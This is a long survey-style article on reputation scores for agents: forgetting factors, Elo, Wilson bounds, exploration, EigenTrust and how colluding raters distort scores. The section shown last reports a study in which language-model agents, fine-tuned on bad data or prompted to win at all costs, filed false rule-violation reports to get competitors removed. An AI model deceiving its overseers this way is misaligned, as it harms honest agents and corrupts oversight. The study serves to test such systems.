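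The rule of thumb also leaves out how far the reliability moves, which matters a lot. For an agent that alternates between 0.9 and 0.3 every 200 interactions, the rule with m = 200 gives λ = 0.995. That has a half-life of 138 interactions, so the score spends most of each spell catching up. Its typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.29, little better than the 0.30 from a constant score of 0.6. With λ = 0.9 the error is 0.13, close to the best that any moving average can do here. If the agent alternates between 0.85 and 0.75 instead, a long plain average that sits near 0.80 beats every moving average, because the changes are too small to be worth tracking through the noise.

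### A ceiling on the score

Jøsang and Ismail also combined the Beta rule with a forgetting factor λ, which gives the fading rule from the earlier test. The rater has to store only two numbers, the faded totals of positive and negative evidence.

With one unit of evidence per round, total evidence levels off at 1/(1 − λ), or ten units when λ is 0.9. An agent that never fails can therefore have at most ten units of success and none of failure, so its score approaches (10 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 11/12, or about 0.917, but never passes it. The score of an agent that always fails approaches 1/12.

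Sarker and colleagues use this rule with λ = 0.9 in their third rating method, and their appendix states both limits. After each game, a language model counts each partner's good and bad acts, such as keeping a commitment or contradicting an earlier vote without explanation. A program then scales the counts to add up to one, so a game with one good act and no bad ones counts as much as a game with ten good acts. Since the agents played only 20 games, total evidence was at most 8.8 and the highest possible score was 0.907. If the program had counted every act separately, at five acts a game, the ceiling would have been 51/52.

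The ceiling is harmless if the rater only compares agents with one another, but it can cause serious mistakes if a decision depends on the score passing a threshold. Suppose a company lets agents work unsupervised once their score passes 0.95. With λ = 0.9, no agent would ever qualify, however good it was. With λ = 0.98, the ceiling rises to 0.98 and a flawless agent would qualify after 23 tasks.

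Forgetting also limits how sure a rater can be. ElSalamouny and colleagues prove that the two parameters of the Beta distribution cannot sum to more than 2 + 1/(1 − λ) when λ is at least 0.5. For λ = 0.9 the limit is 12, the sum an ordinary Beta rule reaches after ten observations. (Their text gives a sum of ten and eight observations, but their proposition gives twelve and ten.) After a thousand tasks, the ordinary rule typically gives the 80% agent a 95% range of 0.78 to 0.82. The forgetting rule still gives about 0.48 to 0.94, so the rater can hardly rule out that the agent succeeds no more than half the time.

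Once the total has levelled off at ten, the score is (10 × moving average + 1)/12, so the imaginary observations pull it one sixth of the way from the moving average towards 0.5. This accounts for the 80% agent's long-run average of 0.75 and standard deviation of 0.076 under this rule earlier. Mundinger and Le Boudec's version has no permanent imaginary observations, so a long enough run of successes brings the score arbitrarily close to 1.

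### Ratings that depend on an opponent

Chess ratings have a constant step too, but the outcome of a game depends on two players. In the Elo system, the winner takes points from the loser equal to a constant K times the predicted probability that the winner would lose. This prediction is an S-shaped function of the gap between the two ratings, so beating a much lower-rated player earns almost nothing. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) describes this as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step, which means that each game moves the ratings a little in the direction that would have made its result more probable.

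Cortez and Tossounian prove that the starting ratings stop mattering in the long run. They compare two copies of a league that start with different ratings but have the same matchups and winners. No game can increase the overall distance between the two sets of ratings, and on average the distance shrinks, so both copies converge to the same stationary distribution. The proof requires K to be small compared with the scale of the ratings. This is easily true in chess, where a player can gain at most 10 to 40 points in a game and the scale is around 1,000. Any rating is possible in the stationary distribution, but extreme ratings are exponentially rare.

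The average rating differs from the true skill because the prediction curve bends. Suppose that two players only ever play each other and one wins 80% of the games. On the usual chess scale, an 80% chance corresponds to a gap of 241 points. Each game changes a rating by K times the difference between result and prediction. These changes must average zero in the long run, so the predicted chance must average exactly 80%. The curve flattens as the gap widens, so if the gap fluctuated around 241, the average prediction would be a little less than 80%. The average gap must therefore be wider than 241 points.

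With K = 40, the gap between these two players averages about 253 points, with a standard deviation of about 86. With K = 10, it averages about 244, with a standard deviation of about 42. Cutting K to a quarter removes three quarters of the bias but only half of the fluctuation. An ordinary moving average has no such bias because its long-run average equals the agent's reliability.

Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove that, for whole leagues, Elo's predicted chance of winning is unbiased when averaged over the opponents a player meets, even though the ratings themselves are biased. The long-run average prediction is therefore a reliable guide to how often a player will win, but the ratings slightly exaggerate differences in skill.

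They also show that averaging a score over time helps when the score never settles. Their main theorem is about the average of a player's ratings after a warm-up period, in a variant of Elo that caps the ratings. One part of the squared error of these averages shrinks as the number of games grows, and the other is proportional to the step. Averaging removes the fluctuation but leaves the bias, so the step should be smaller for a longer run of games. With the right step, Elo learns true ratings about as fast as the best methods that wait until all the games are over.

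Speed also depends on who plays whom. If two groups of players never play each other, no number of games can place them on one scale. When the pairings mix everyone well, the number of games each player needs is modest and grows slowly with the size of the league.

The theorem predicts how the error scales better than it predicts the error's size. Its bound includes a factor of e⁴ᴹ, where M is the farthest any player's rating is from the average, in units of about 174 chess points. In a league whose players are up to 500 points from the average, that factor is roughly 100,000. Cortez and Tossounian's bound also grows with the spread of skills. In their simulations, the typical error shrank in proportion to the square root of K when K was small, as their theorem predicts, but not when K was large.

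### Thin records and idle agents

Every score so far has been a best estimate, which can rank a lucky newcomer above an agent with a long, good record, even though few people would choose the newcomer for an important job. An agent that has finished all three of its tasks has a Beta score of 4/5, or 0.80, while one that has finished 80 out of 100 has a score of 81/102, or 0.79.

Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, handle this with a deliberately pessimistic score. In their design, several language-model agents write to one shared memory, and a program decides which entry to keep when two of them conflict. The decision depends partly on each agent's record of correct entries. For high-stakes decisions, the design uses the lower end of the Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a proportion:

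[ p̂ + z²/2n − z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the share of correct entries, n is their total number and z is 1.96. The formula gives the lowest reliability at which the observed share would be within 1.96 standard deviations of its expected value. If the reliability were any lower, a record this good would be implausibly lucky.

| Record | Beta score | Wilson lower bound |
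|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 8 out of 10 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 80 out of 100 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 800 out of 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The Wilson bound ranks the veteran far above the newcomer. It converges to the reliability when the Beta rule does, but from below and more slowly. Its gap from the true reliability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the Beta rule's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With a hundred times as many tasks, the gap for the 80% agent falls from about 0.31 to 0.026. For an agent with no failures, the formula simplifies to n/(n + 3.84), so the agent needs 73 tasks to reach 0.95.

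The Wilson bound is a poor estimate of reliability and would fail a test for low bias. It is still a sensible rule for deciding whom to trust with high-stakes tasks, because an agent's true reliability falls below the bound only about 2.5% of the time. However, new agents start with very low scores, and a system that hires by score may never give them the chance to raise those scores.

A separate problem is what to do with the score of an agent that has stopped working. In the design by Jlassi and colleagues, trust drifts back towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days:

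trust now = 0.5 + (last trust − 0.5) × ½^(days since / 30)

An agent that left with a score of 0.80 has 0.65 after a month and 0.575 after two. The score falls because an old record is weaker evidence of what the agent is like today, especially if somebody may have replaced the model behind it. Jlassi and colleagues also keep a separate record for each subject, so an agent with a good record in coding starts at 0.5 in medicine.

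Under the rule from Yu and colleagues, a score doesn't change until the two agents meet again. In the Beta version from Sarker and colleagues, old evidence fades after every game, even when the game produced no new evidence. This resembles the 30-day rule but works much more slowly. Evidence has a half-life of about seven games, but an agent with a score of 0.75 and ten units of evidence needs 19 games without new evidence before its score is halfway back to 0.5, because the fading evidence outweighs the two imaginary observations for most of that time.

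Yu and colleagues faced the opposite problem, a score that gets stuck near zero. Their agents share data only if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds a constant divided by the partner's score. Halving the score doubles the benefit required, and as the score approaches zero, the required benefit grows without limit. Two agents that refused each other for long enough would never cooperate again, even if cooperation became very valuable. Yu and colleagues therefore set a small positive minimum for the score, so that a large enough benefit can always restart the exchange.

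Because trust drifts back to 0.5, bad agents can also raise their trust by doing nothing. Under the 30-day rule, an agent whose failures have lowered its trust to 0.20 will be back at 0.45, nearly the same as a newcomer, after 78 days of inactivity. If the agent failed because it lacked ability, the system has received no evidence in that time to justify the higher score.

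## When the best-rated agents get most of the work

The update rules above can learn an agent's reliability as long as outcomes keep arriving. But when customers use the scores to choose whom to hire, an agent with a low score often gets no work, so raters get no new evidence about it.

Suppose a veteran agent with a reliability of 0.55 has done thousands of tasks and its score has settled at 0.55. A newcomer with a reliability of 0.84 joins with a score of 0.50, the Beta rule's starting score for every agent. If every customer hires the agent with the higher score, nobody ever hires the newcomer, and its score stays at 0.50 however long the market runs, even though the Beta rule is working correctly.

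A single trial helps less than one might expect. If the newcomer fails it, its score drops to 0.33 and it gets no more work. If it succeeds, its score rises to 0.67 and customers keep hiring it, but a failure on the second task takes it back to 0.50. Overall, the newcomer falls below 0.55 and stops getting work about 32% of the time. Otherwise, its score approaches 0.84.

The errors that remain are therefore underestimates, because an overrated agent gets work, fails at it and loses its high score, while an underrated agent gets no work and keeps its low one.

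### Two experts and a head start

Ban and Linial studied a market that is more favorable to the lower-rated agent, because disappointed users turn to it. Two experts each have a fixed probability of satisfying a user. In every round, each user first asks the expert with the higher reputation and, if that expert fails, asks the other. An expert gains one point for each satisfied user and loses none for failures. Many real scores, such as counts of links, citations and sales, also leave out bad experiences.

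Let e₁ be the leader's probability of success, e₂ the follower's and N the number of users. All N users ask the leader, who satisfies e₁N of them on average. The other (1 − e₁)N ask the follower, who satisfies e₂(1 − e₁)N. The leader stays ahead if it gains at least as many points per round as the follower, which means

e₁ / (1 − e₁) ≥ e₂, or equivalently 1/e₁ − 1/e₂ ≤ 1.

Leading therefore helps an expert as much as multiplying their expertise by 1/(1 − e₁) would. The results for Ban and Linial's two pairs of experts are below.

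| Leader | Follower | Leader's points per 100 users | Follower's points | Long-run leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, 0.55 | Red, 0.84 | 55 | 37.8 | Green |
| Red, 0.84 | Green, 0.55 | 84 | 8.8 | Red |
| Blue, 0.35 | Orange, 0.54 | 35 | 35.1 | Orange |
| Orange, 0.54 | Blue, 0.35 | 54 | 16.1 | Orange |

Green stays ahead of Red, although Red is far better, because Red only meets the 45% of users whom Green has disappointed. In this pair, whichever agent starts ahead stays ahead. Orange does overtake Blue, but while behind it gains only a tenth of a point on Blue per 100 users. Chance moves the gap by about eight points a round, so luck largely determines when Orange takes the lead. After that, Orange gains more than three times as many points as Blue and stays ahead.

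A leader with an expertise above one half can stay ahead of even a perfect follower. These results hold with probability approaching 1 as the number of users grows, but in a small market a lucky streak can still reverse the order.

A longer list can also stay in reverse order. Four experts with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, ranked in that order, gain about 30, 28, 25 and 17 points per 100 users, so the expert who never fails stays last.

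Forgetting old evidence doesn't help. If the system multiplies every reputation by 0.9 each round, Green's levels off at 550 points per 100 users and Red's at 378. Delays in learning whether an expert's advice was good don't change the order either. It is still reasonable for users to prefer the higher-rated expert, since Ban and Linial prove that, without other information, the higher-rated of two experts is at least as likely as not to be the better one.

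### Loyal users and recorded failures

Suppose satisfied users return to the same expert next time and go back to the ranking only after a failure. The leader now keeps its place only if

1/e₁ − 1/e₂ ≤ (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂).

For Green and Red, the left side is 0.63 and the right side is 0.07, so Red takes over. Ban and Linial's summary swaps the winners when this condition fails, but their worked example has them right. Even while Green tops the ranking, it satisfies only about 23 of every 100 users per round once habits have settled, while Red satisfies about 70 because it keeps the users it gets. With loyalty, any imperfect leader can now lose to a good enough rival, but the leader still has a smaller head start. A follower needs an expertise of about 0.61 to overtake Green.

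A system that records only failures has the opposite problem. The leader serves everyone and loses (1 − e₁)N points per round, while the follower loses (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)N, which is less unless the follower always fails. The leader's score therefore falls faster, so no lead lasts, with or without loyal users. Ban and Linial show that, without loyalty, each expert leads for a share of the time proportional to e/(1 − e). Red would lead about 81% of the time, so a customer who looked once would have about a one-in-five chance of finding Green on top.

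Counting both successes and failures works better. If a success adds 0.6 points and a failure subtracts 0.4, Green gains 15 points per 100 users as the leader, while Red gains about 20 as the follower. Under Ban and Linial's general condition, Red ends up ahead whichever expert leads at first, provided successes carry between about 10% and 69% of the weight. This range depends on the experts' abilities, which the designer doesn't know.

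### Reviews from people who expected to like the product

Buyers also differ in taste, and they know part of their taste before they buy. In the model in *Learning from Reviews* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022), a product's quality is either high (1) or low (0). A customer's satisfaction is that quality, plus a taste known beforehand and a taste discovered in use, minus the price. Customers buy if they expect their satisfaction to be positive, and then review the product according to how satisfied they are. Reviews therefore come only from customers who expected to be satisfied, which the paper calls the selection effect.

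In one example, a free product of low quality gets better reviews when its reputation is worse. Customers know their own tastes, which are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and using the product reveals nothing more about them. They leave a "like" if their satisfaction is at least zero. When people are nearly sure that the quality is high, almost everyone takes the product and half of them like it. When people are nearly sure that it is low, only those with a positive taste take it, and all of them like it.

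If customers naively read the share of likes, s, as the probability that the quality is high, everyone with a taste above −s takes the product, and a fraction 1/(1 + s) of them like it. The share converges to about 0.62, where s = 1/(1 + s), although only half of all people would like the product. In *Fast and Slow Learning From Reviews*, an earlier version of the same work, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017) report that learning typically fails when customers ignore selection.

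Customers who apply Bayes' rule and know how tastes are distributed can still learn a product's quality, but only if some of them would buy it even when its reputation is at its worst. If the most enthusiastic customer would refuse a product that everyone believes to be bad, an unlucky run of reviews can end all sales. Without new reviews, a good product then keeps its bad reputation, like the newcomer with a score of 0.50.

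Customers must also be able to account for what kinds of people were buying at each point. Someone who sees every review and purchase decision in order can work out what each earlier customer believed, and so what kind of person would have bought then. A customer who sees only the overall share of likes can't do this, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a customer still learns the quality if the range of shares a good product could get, whatever buyers believed, doesn't overlap with the range for a bad one. If a good product gets 55% to 80% likes, depending on beliefs, and a bad one gets 40% to 60%, a share of 58% could come from either, even after a million reviews.

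### How fast customers learn

When learning succeeds, it is exponentially fast. Suppose 70% of buyers like a good product, 50% like a bad one, and customers start with even odds. Each like multiplies the odds that the product is good by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each dislike multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the product is good, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082

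per review. After 100 reviews, the odds are typically around 3,700 to 1. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can tell two probability distributions apart. In the full model, the percentages shift with customers' beliefs, but as the beliefs approach the truth the percentages settle, and so does the rate.

The speed depends on there being only two possible qualities. Estimating a reliability that could be any number is much slower, which is why it took 246 tasks to place the 80% agent within 0.05. A claim of exponential convergence may apply only to deciding whether an agent is good or bad, and not to estimating how good it is.

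Customers learn faster from finer ratings. Suppose the likes for the good product split into 40% "great" and 30% "good", and those for the bad one into 20% and 30%. The same calculation gives 0.124 per review instead of 0.082, so customers learn about 50% faster. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that finer ratings always help if people still draw the line between the old categories in the same place. Telling customers about earlier buyers' tastes also helps, for example by showing separately what economists and climate scientists thought of a book about both subjects.

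Adding rating options can slow learning if it changes where people draw the lines between ratings. Suppose a site adds a middle option and most people switch to it. The good product now gets 20% "great", 60% "fine" and 20% "poor", and the bad one gets 15%, 55% and 30%. The learning rate falls to 0.029, about a third of the rate with only likes and dislikes.

Customers can also learn more slowly from the full sequence of reviews than from a summary. Suppose the site reports what share of all visitors bought the product and liked it. A good product with a good reputation might reach 60%. A bad one might reach 45% while people think it is good and 25% once they know it is bad. Customers who see the full history know what earlier visitors believed, so they have to tell 60% from 45%. Those who see only the summary assume that earlier visitors have found out the truth by now, so they have to tell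 60% from 25%, which is easier. The summary is faster only when good beliefs raise the share of favourable reviews. When good beliefs lower it, as in the free product example, the full history is faster.

### Newest reviews, herding and missing records

Most people read a few reviews rather than all of them, and many sites put the newest first. Baek, Dinev and Lykouris (2024), in *Social Learning with Limited Attention*, show that this gives bad reviews more exposure, even when reviewers' tastes play no part. In their simplest example, half of all buyers have a good experience, and each visitor reads only the latest review. Two thirds of visitors buy after a positive review and one third after a negative one. The top review changes only when someone buys, so a negative review stays there for three visitors on average and a positive one for one and a half. Visitors therefore see a negative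 review two thirds of the time, and about 44% of all visitors buy, compared with 50% if the site showed a random review.

Beliefs in this model never converge, because each visitor relies on one or a few reviews however many exist. The full record can therefore give the right answer while visitors' beliefs keep fluctuating around a wrong one. Baek and colleagues found that when quality changes over time, showing the newest reviews first gives visitors more accurate beliefs than showing random ones, but still earns less. Showing reviews picked at random from a larger window of recent ones can do better than either. If a seller lowers the price after bad reviews and raises it after good ones, so that visitors are always equally likely to buy, new reviews replace the bad ones as quickly as the good ones.

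Herding slows convergence even where it doesn't prevent it, because the first ratings affect the average for much longer. If each rating is weighted 40% toward the existing average and 60% toward the rater's own opinion, an error in the first rating shrinks roughly as n^(−0.6) instead of 1/n. After 1,000 ratings, about 1.8% of that error remains, compared with 0.1% without herding.

Xie and colleagues estimated the strength of herding from ratings collected in 2013 for 284 Amazon products and 111 TripAdvisor hotels, each with at least 2,000 ratings. It averaged 37% on Amazon and 42% on TripAdvisor. They calculated that giving somewhat more weight to recent ratings would speed up convergence by 41% on Amazon and 62% on TripAdvisor. The plain average converges fastest of the rules they compared when there is no herding. Herding gives early ratings extra influence because later ratings copy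 them, and a mild preference for recent ratings offsets this. The gains are a fitted model's predictions about how many ratings a site would need, and Xie and colleagues did not test them on a live site.

Sites also show some events more often than others, such as successful projects more than failed ones. Zhao (2026, *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*) proves that agents can correct for this if they know how often each kind of decision appears. Suppose a site displays half of all approvals and a tenth of all rejections, and an agent sees 30 approvals and 4 rejections from 100 predecessors. Dividing by the display rates gives 60 approvals and 40 rejections. If the site never displayed rejections, the agent could still find their number by subtracting the 60 approvals from 100. Agents who make this correction eventually choose correctly if their private evidence is sometimes strong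 enough to overturn any earlier belief.

However, Zhao shows that learning can fail under this correction if agents make even an arbitrarily small error about the display rates. If agents think that the site displays every approval when it omits a few, they treat each gap in the record as proof of a rejection, and some act on it. Zhao shows that such mistakes never die out, but not how common they are. An evaluator should still check whether a correction for missing records uses measured or assumed display rates.

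### Can a good newcomer recover?

Simulations often give every agent a steady stream of tasks, so none of these failures would show up. A better test is to let the scores decide who gets the work, start a good newcomer with a low score, and see whether the score recovers.

For example, the veteran has a reliability and a settled score of 0.55. The newcomer has a reliability of 0.84 but a score of 0.20, as if it had succeeded twice in ten tasks. The test measures the share of runs in which the newcomer's score comes within 0.05 of 0.84, and how many jobs across the whole market that takes. Repeating the test with the starting scores swapped is useful because a system that ranks the agents correctly from only one of the two starts has preserved the ranking it was given. If customers always hire the top scorer, the newcomer's score never recovers unless the update rule changes scores without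 new evidence.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means reserving some jobs for agents that the scores would pass over. In Ban and Linial's model, suppose a fraction x of users start with the lower-rated expert. The leader then satisfies e₁(1 − xe₂) of all users and the follower e₂(1 − (1 − x)e₁), so the follower overtakes when

1/e₁ − 1/e₂ > 1 − 2x.

For Red to overtake Green, x must be above about 19%. A user who starts with Green needs 1.45 attempts on average, and one who starts with Red needs 1.16. So 100 users make 145 attempts if Green holds the lead for good and everyone starts there, and 116 if everyone starts with Red. If x is 20%, they make about 122 once exploration has put Red in front, six more than if everyone started with Red. These extra attempts continue for as long as the policy does, and they bring no benefit if the better expert was leading all along.

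A system needs less exploration when its score measures the rate of success, because a newcomer needs only enough trials to correct its score. The newcomer in the test needs about 13 tasks for its average score to pass 0.55. That takes about 260 jobs in total if the system reserves 5% of them for the newcomer, and about 1,300 if it reserves 1%. But the newcomer's quality isn't known in advance, and if its reliability were 0.20, reserving 5% of jobs for it would cause about 18 extra failures per 1,000 jobs, indefinitely.

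Designers can reduce this loss by giving low scorers a smaller share of jobs over time. If job t goes to a low scorer with probability 5/t, low scorers get about 43 of the first 10,000 jobs and about 12 of the next 90,000. Every agent that stays in the market eventually gets as many trials as it needs, but one that joins at job 10,000 would wait about 125,000 jobs for its 13 trials.

Exploration works better when it is based on each agent's own record. Statisticians study this as the k-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must divide plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Ban and Linial note that such strategies beat always choosing the top scorer in the long run. One simple version ranks agents by the upper end of the Wilson interval instead of the lower end. An agent with no record gets an upper end of 1, so customers try it straight away. If it succeeds in only two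 of its first ten tasks, the upper end drops to 0.51, and customers go back to the veteran. In rare cases a good agent can start that badly, so a small fixed share of reserved jobs is still useful.

The customers in these trials bear the risk, and later customers get most of the benefit. Limiting the trials to cheap, easy jobs would lower that risk, but the scores would then apply only to easy work.

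## When scores are built from other agents' reports

Those trials help later customers only if the customers who took the risk truthfully report what happened. Suppose a quarter of the reports about the 80% agent come from rivals who always report a failure. The share of reported successes then settles at 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, and collecting more reports doesn't correct the error. A customer who knew which reports came from rivals could ignore them and get back to 0.80. So a pooled score depends on how reliable the reporters are, and the system has to estimate that too, often from the same reports.

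### EigenTrust, step by step

EigenTrust, a reputation system for file-sharing networks, uses a single score to rate a peer as a source of files and to weight its opinions of other peers in proportion to that score. Kamvar and colleagues justify this by assuming that peers who send good files are also likely to report honestly.

The calculation starts from each peer's own downloads. Peer i subtracts the number of bad files it got from peer j from the number of good ones, which gives sᵢⱼ. It then replaces negative results with zero and divides by the total:

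cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0)

Each peer's opinions now add up to 1, so no peer can help its friends by giving them very high scores. But the division also loses information. A peer that sent only bad files gets the same zero as a stranger, and an opinion of 1 may only mean that peer i has no positive opinion of anyone else.

The computer then repeats one step until the scores stop changing:

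new tⱼ = (1 − a) × Σᵢ cᵢⱼ tᵢ + a × pⱼ

Here tⱼ is peer j's score, p divides one unit of trust among a few *pre-trusted* peers, such as the network's founders, and a is the weight on them. A peer with no positive opinions of others uses p instead.

A peer's score is the share of time a visitor moving from peer to peer would spend there. At each step, the visitor jumps back to a pre-trusted peer with probability a, and otherwise follows the current peer's opinions about where to go next. Without the jumps, a visitor who entered a group whose members praise only each other would never leave.

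The jumps also guarantee a single final answer. If the step is applied to two sets of scores that each add up to 1, the contribution from p is the same for both and cancels out of their difference. Passing the rest of the difference through the peers' opinions cannot enlarge it, and the step then multiplies it by 1 − a. Each round therefore reduces the total gap to at most 1 − a times its previous size. The step leaves final scores unchanged, so two different final answers would have to stay the same distance apart, which is impossible. *Notes on the Second Eigenvalue of the Google Matrix* (Nussbaum, 2003) gives this argument for any calculation of this form.

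The same factor also sets how fast the scores converge. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, is the same calculation with web links in place of opinions and a weight of a = 0.15 on the jumps. *Deeper Inside PageRank* (Langville and Meyer, 2004) estimates the number of rounds needed to reach a tolerance τ as log τ / log(1 − a). For τ = one millionth, that is about 270 rounds with a = 0.05, 85 with a = 0.15, and 20 with a = 0.5. A larger a speeds convergence because it gives less weight to the peers' reports.

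This estimate is a worst case, and EigenTrust's simulated networks settled much sooner. But Nussbaum shows that the worst case occurs when two separate groups each praise only their own members. A ring of colluding peers can be one of those groups.

### Two agents that praise each other

Suppose three peers, A, B and C, send good files 95%, 60% and 30% of the time, and each has downloaded twenty files from each of the others. A is the only pre-trusted peer, which is the best choice because A is the most reliable. A got 12 good files and 8 bad ones from B, a balance of +4, and 6 good and 14 bad from C, a balance of −8, which is set to zero. All of A's trust therefore goes to B, although B is mediocre.

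| Reports | Weight on A as pre-trusted peer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 |
| B and C praise only each other | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| B and C praise only each other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Honest reports produce the correct ranking. When B and C hide A's good files and praise each other, A, the best peer, ranks last. B's score starts at zero, jumps to 0.85, falls to 0.13 and rises to 0.74, and after 24 rounds every score is within 0.01 of its final value. The calculation has converged to its unique answer, but that answer ranks the peers incorrectly. A ranks first only if the parameter a is above about 0.38.

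The ring's scores depend on A's trust in B. If A had trusted neither member of the ring, both would have scored zero. A ring therefore needs at least one member that outsiders have some reason to trust. If outsiders give a closed ring an amount f of trust per round, the ring ends up holding f(1 − a)/a, which is about 5.7f when a is 0.15.

The simulations by Kamvar and colleagues fit this. In one test, malicious peers made up 40% of the network, sent only bad files and vouched for one another in a chain, but none earned trust from outside the ring. About 87% of downloads were bad when peers chose sources at random. With EigenTrust, about 10% were bad, and roughly half of those came from honest peers' mistakes.

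In another test, some of the malicious peers sent only good files and gave all their trust to others that sent only bad ones. These spies needed about 400 good uploads to get 5,000 bad files onto the network, while colluding peers that each sent a mix of good and bad files needed more than 1,000. Kamvar and colleagues also found that without pre-trusted peers, a ring raised its members' scores a great deal, and they warn that no pre-trusted peer must belong to a ring. They suggest having very few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, but otherwise leave open how to choose them.

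### Weighting raters by their distance from the consensus

If nobody can name trustworthy peers in advance, a system can judge raters by how far their ratings are from everyone else's. *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System* (de Kerchove and Van Dooren, 2007) does this for raters who score items between 0 and 1. The method starts by averaging all ratings with equal weight. It then computes each rater's divergence d, the average squared distance between their ratings and the current scores, and sets the rater's new weight to c − d, where c is a constant. It repeats the averaging and reweighting until the scores stop changing. A very large c gives nearly the plain average, while the smallest c that keeps all weights from going negative reduces the influence of outliers most.

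Their theorem is that the scores converge to a unique result for any set of ratings, as long as no weight ever becomes negative. They sketch the proof for the case where c is the same for every item. Each round moves the scores uphill on a function, the sum of the squared weights, that has a single peak. Having a unique result is an advantage over an earlier method that divides by the distance instead of subtracting it, because that method's answer can depend on where it starts. But the theorem takes the ratings as given, so it shows only that the calculation settles, not that the consensus is right.

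To see what the peak depends on, suppose honest raters give the 80% agent a score of 0.80, colluding rivals give it 0.20, and c is 0.36, the smallest value that keeps every weight here from being negative.

| Share of honest raters | Plain average | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.20 |

With 60% honest raters, the plain average is closer to the honest reports of 0.80 than to the dishonest reports of 0.20, so honest raters gain weight, which raises the score and gives them still more weight. With 40% honest raters, the dishonest raters gain weight instead and the score falls. Filtering amplifies whatever the majority reports, so a dishonest majority distorts a filtered score more than a plain average.

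De Kerchove and Van Dooren tested the method on 100,000 film ratings by 943 people. They added 237 fake raters, a fifth of the new total, who gave the lowest mark to every film they rated except one favourite. This changed the films' scores by a total of 267 with filtering and 638 with plain averages. When the fake raters gave random marks instead, the totals were 182 and 259. Honest raters were a large majority in both tests, and de Kerchove and Van Dooren call the fake raters' behaviour somewhat naive.

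They also discuss cleverer cheats, who rate most items honestly and lie about a few. They expect that these cheats can't change a score significantly unless their coordinated ratings outnumber the honest ones. But a smaller group can do real harm. Suppose 30% of raters rate nineteen agents honestly and lie only about the 80% agent. Honest raters usually disagree a little, say by an average squared distance of 0.04, and one lie in twenty ratings adds less than 0.01. With the same c of 0.36, the cheats keep almost all their weight, and the 80% agent's score settles at about 0.62, the same as the plain average.

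### An honest majority at the start

Johnson's *Deliberative Curation* also judges AI agents by whether they side with the group. Each agent's voting weight combines a Beta score for its own record with an EigenTrust score. Johnson's admittedly circular argument assumes that honest agents already hold most of that weight. They then win most votes, so their scores rise, their votes count for more, and they win more often.

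Johnson first says the reputation system is meant to achieve an honest majority over time, but later claims only that it reinforces an existing one. He adds that a few malicious agents with a large enough head start could prevent honest agents from ever taking over.

A small example shows how. Three honest newcomers have Beta scores of 0.50 each, and two malicious agents that behaved well until now have 0.90 each. If votes count in proportion to these scores, the malicious agents win by 1.8 to 1.5. After ten such votes, each honest agent has one imaginary success and eleven failures, a score of 0.08, while each malicious agent has 0.95. The weights are now 1.9 against 0.25, although honest agents are still 60% of the voters. (The protocol also caps each agent's weight and lets old evidence fade, which would slow this down.)

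Johnson's simulations look more encouraging. With 100 agents, only 25 of them honest, 80.7% of the items the protocol accepted were good, against 74.0% under an unweighted majority vote. But only 20 of the other 75 agents were malicious. The rest included agents that approved everything, copied others or malfunctioned, so the 75 did not form an opposing bloc. The reported runs vary the mix of agents but not their starting reputations, so they don't test the head start that Johnson worries about.

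Hiding votes until everyone had voted mattered more than weighting them by reputation. In this population, the share of good items fell by 8.6 percentage points without hidden votes and by 6.9 without reputation weights. Some of the simulated agents copied the voter with the highest reputation, and copied votes are counted but add no evidence.

Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings from Community Notes, the system on X in which users rate one another's corrections to posts. On notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the protocol matched the official outcome 99.5% of the time, and a simple majority vote did so 98.0% of the time. On notes with more than 200 ratings, the protocol matched the outcome 95.0% of the time and the majority vote 98.2%. Weighting raters seems to help most when there are few of them, which is also when a small group can most easily become the majority.

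### Rivals that file false reports

A system depends less on majorities if it can check some reports for itself. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this with language models that compete for rewards and can report one another for breaking rules. They used three simulated environments, each lasting 15 rounds:

- In the social environment, 16 to 64 agents advertise products, and 64 simulated users each vote for their favourite post. The rules come from Meta's advertising policies.
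- In the chatbot environment, agents answer the same request in pairs, and five simulated users pick the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's policies.
- In the fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents share a lake of 3,000 fish that regrows unless they overfish it. The rules come from a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which relates to reporting. They made others by prompting a model to win at all costs, and in some cases also encouraged it to misuse reports.

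The first experiments used a naive rule under which any report removes the reported agent for good. In the social and chatbot environments, the agents trained on bad data filed many false reports against competitors, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent reported mostly accurately. An advertiser benefits from removing any competitor, but a fisher gains most from removing whoever is overfishing. Agents prompted to be aggressive made false reports there too, and the reports removed so many agents that the simulation ended within three rounds.

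Another language model, GPT-5 mini, decided which agents had really broken the rules. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents and tended to miss violations, so some of the reports the study counts as false may have been true.

#### RepVote and its successor

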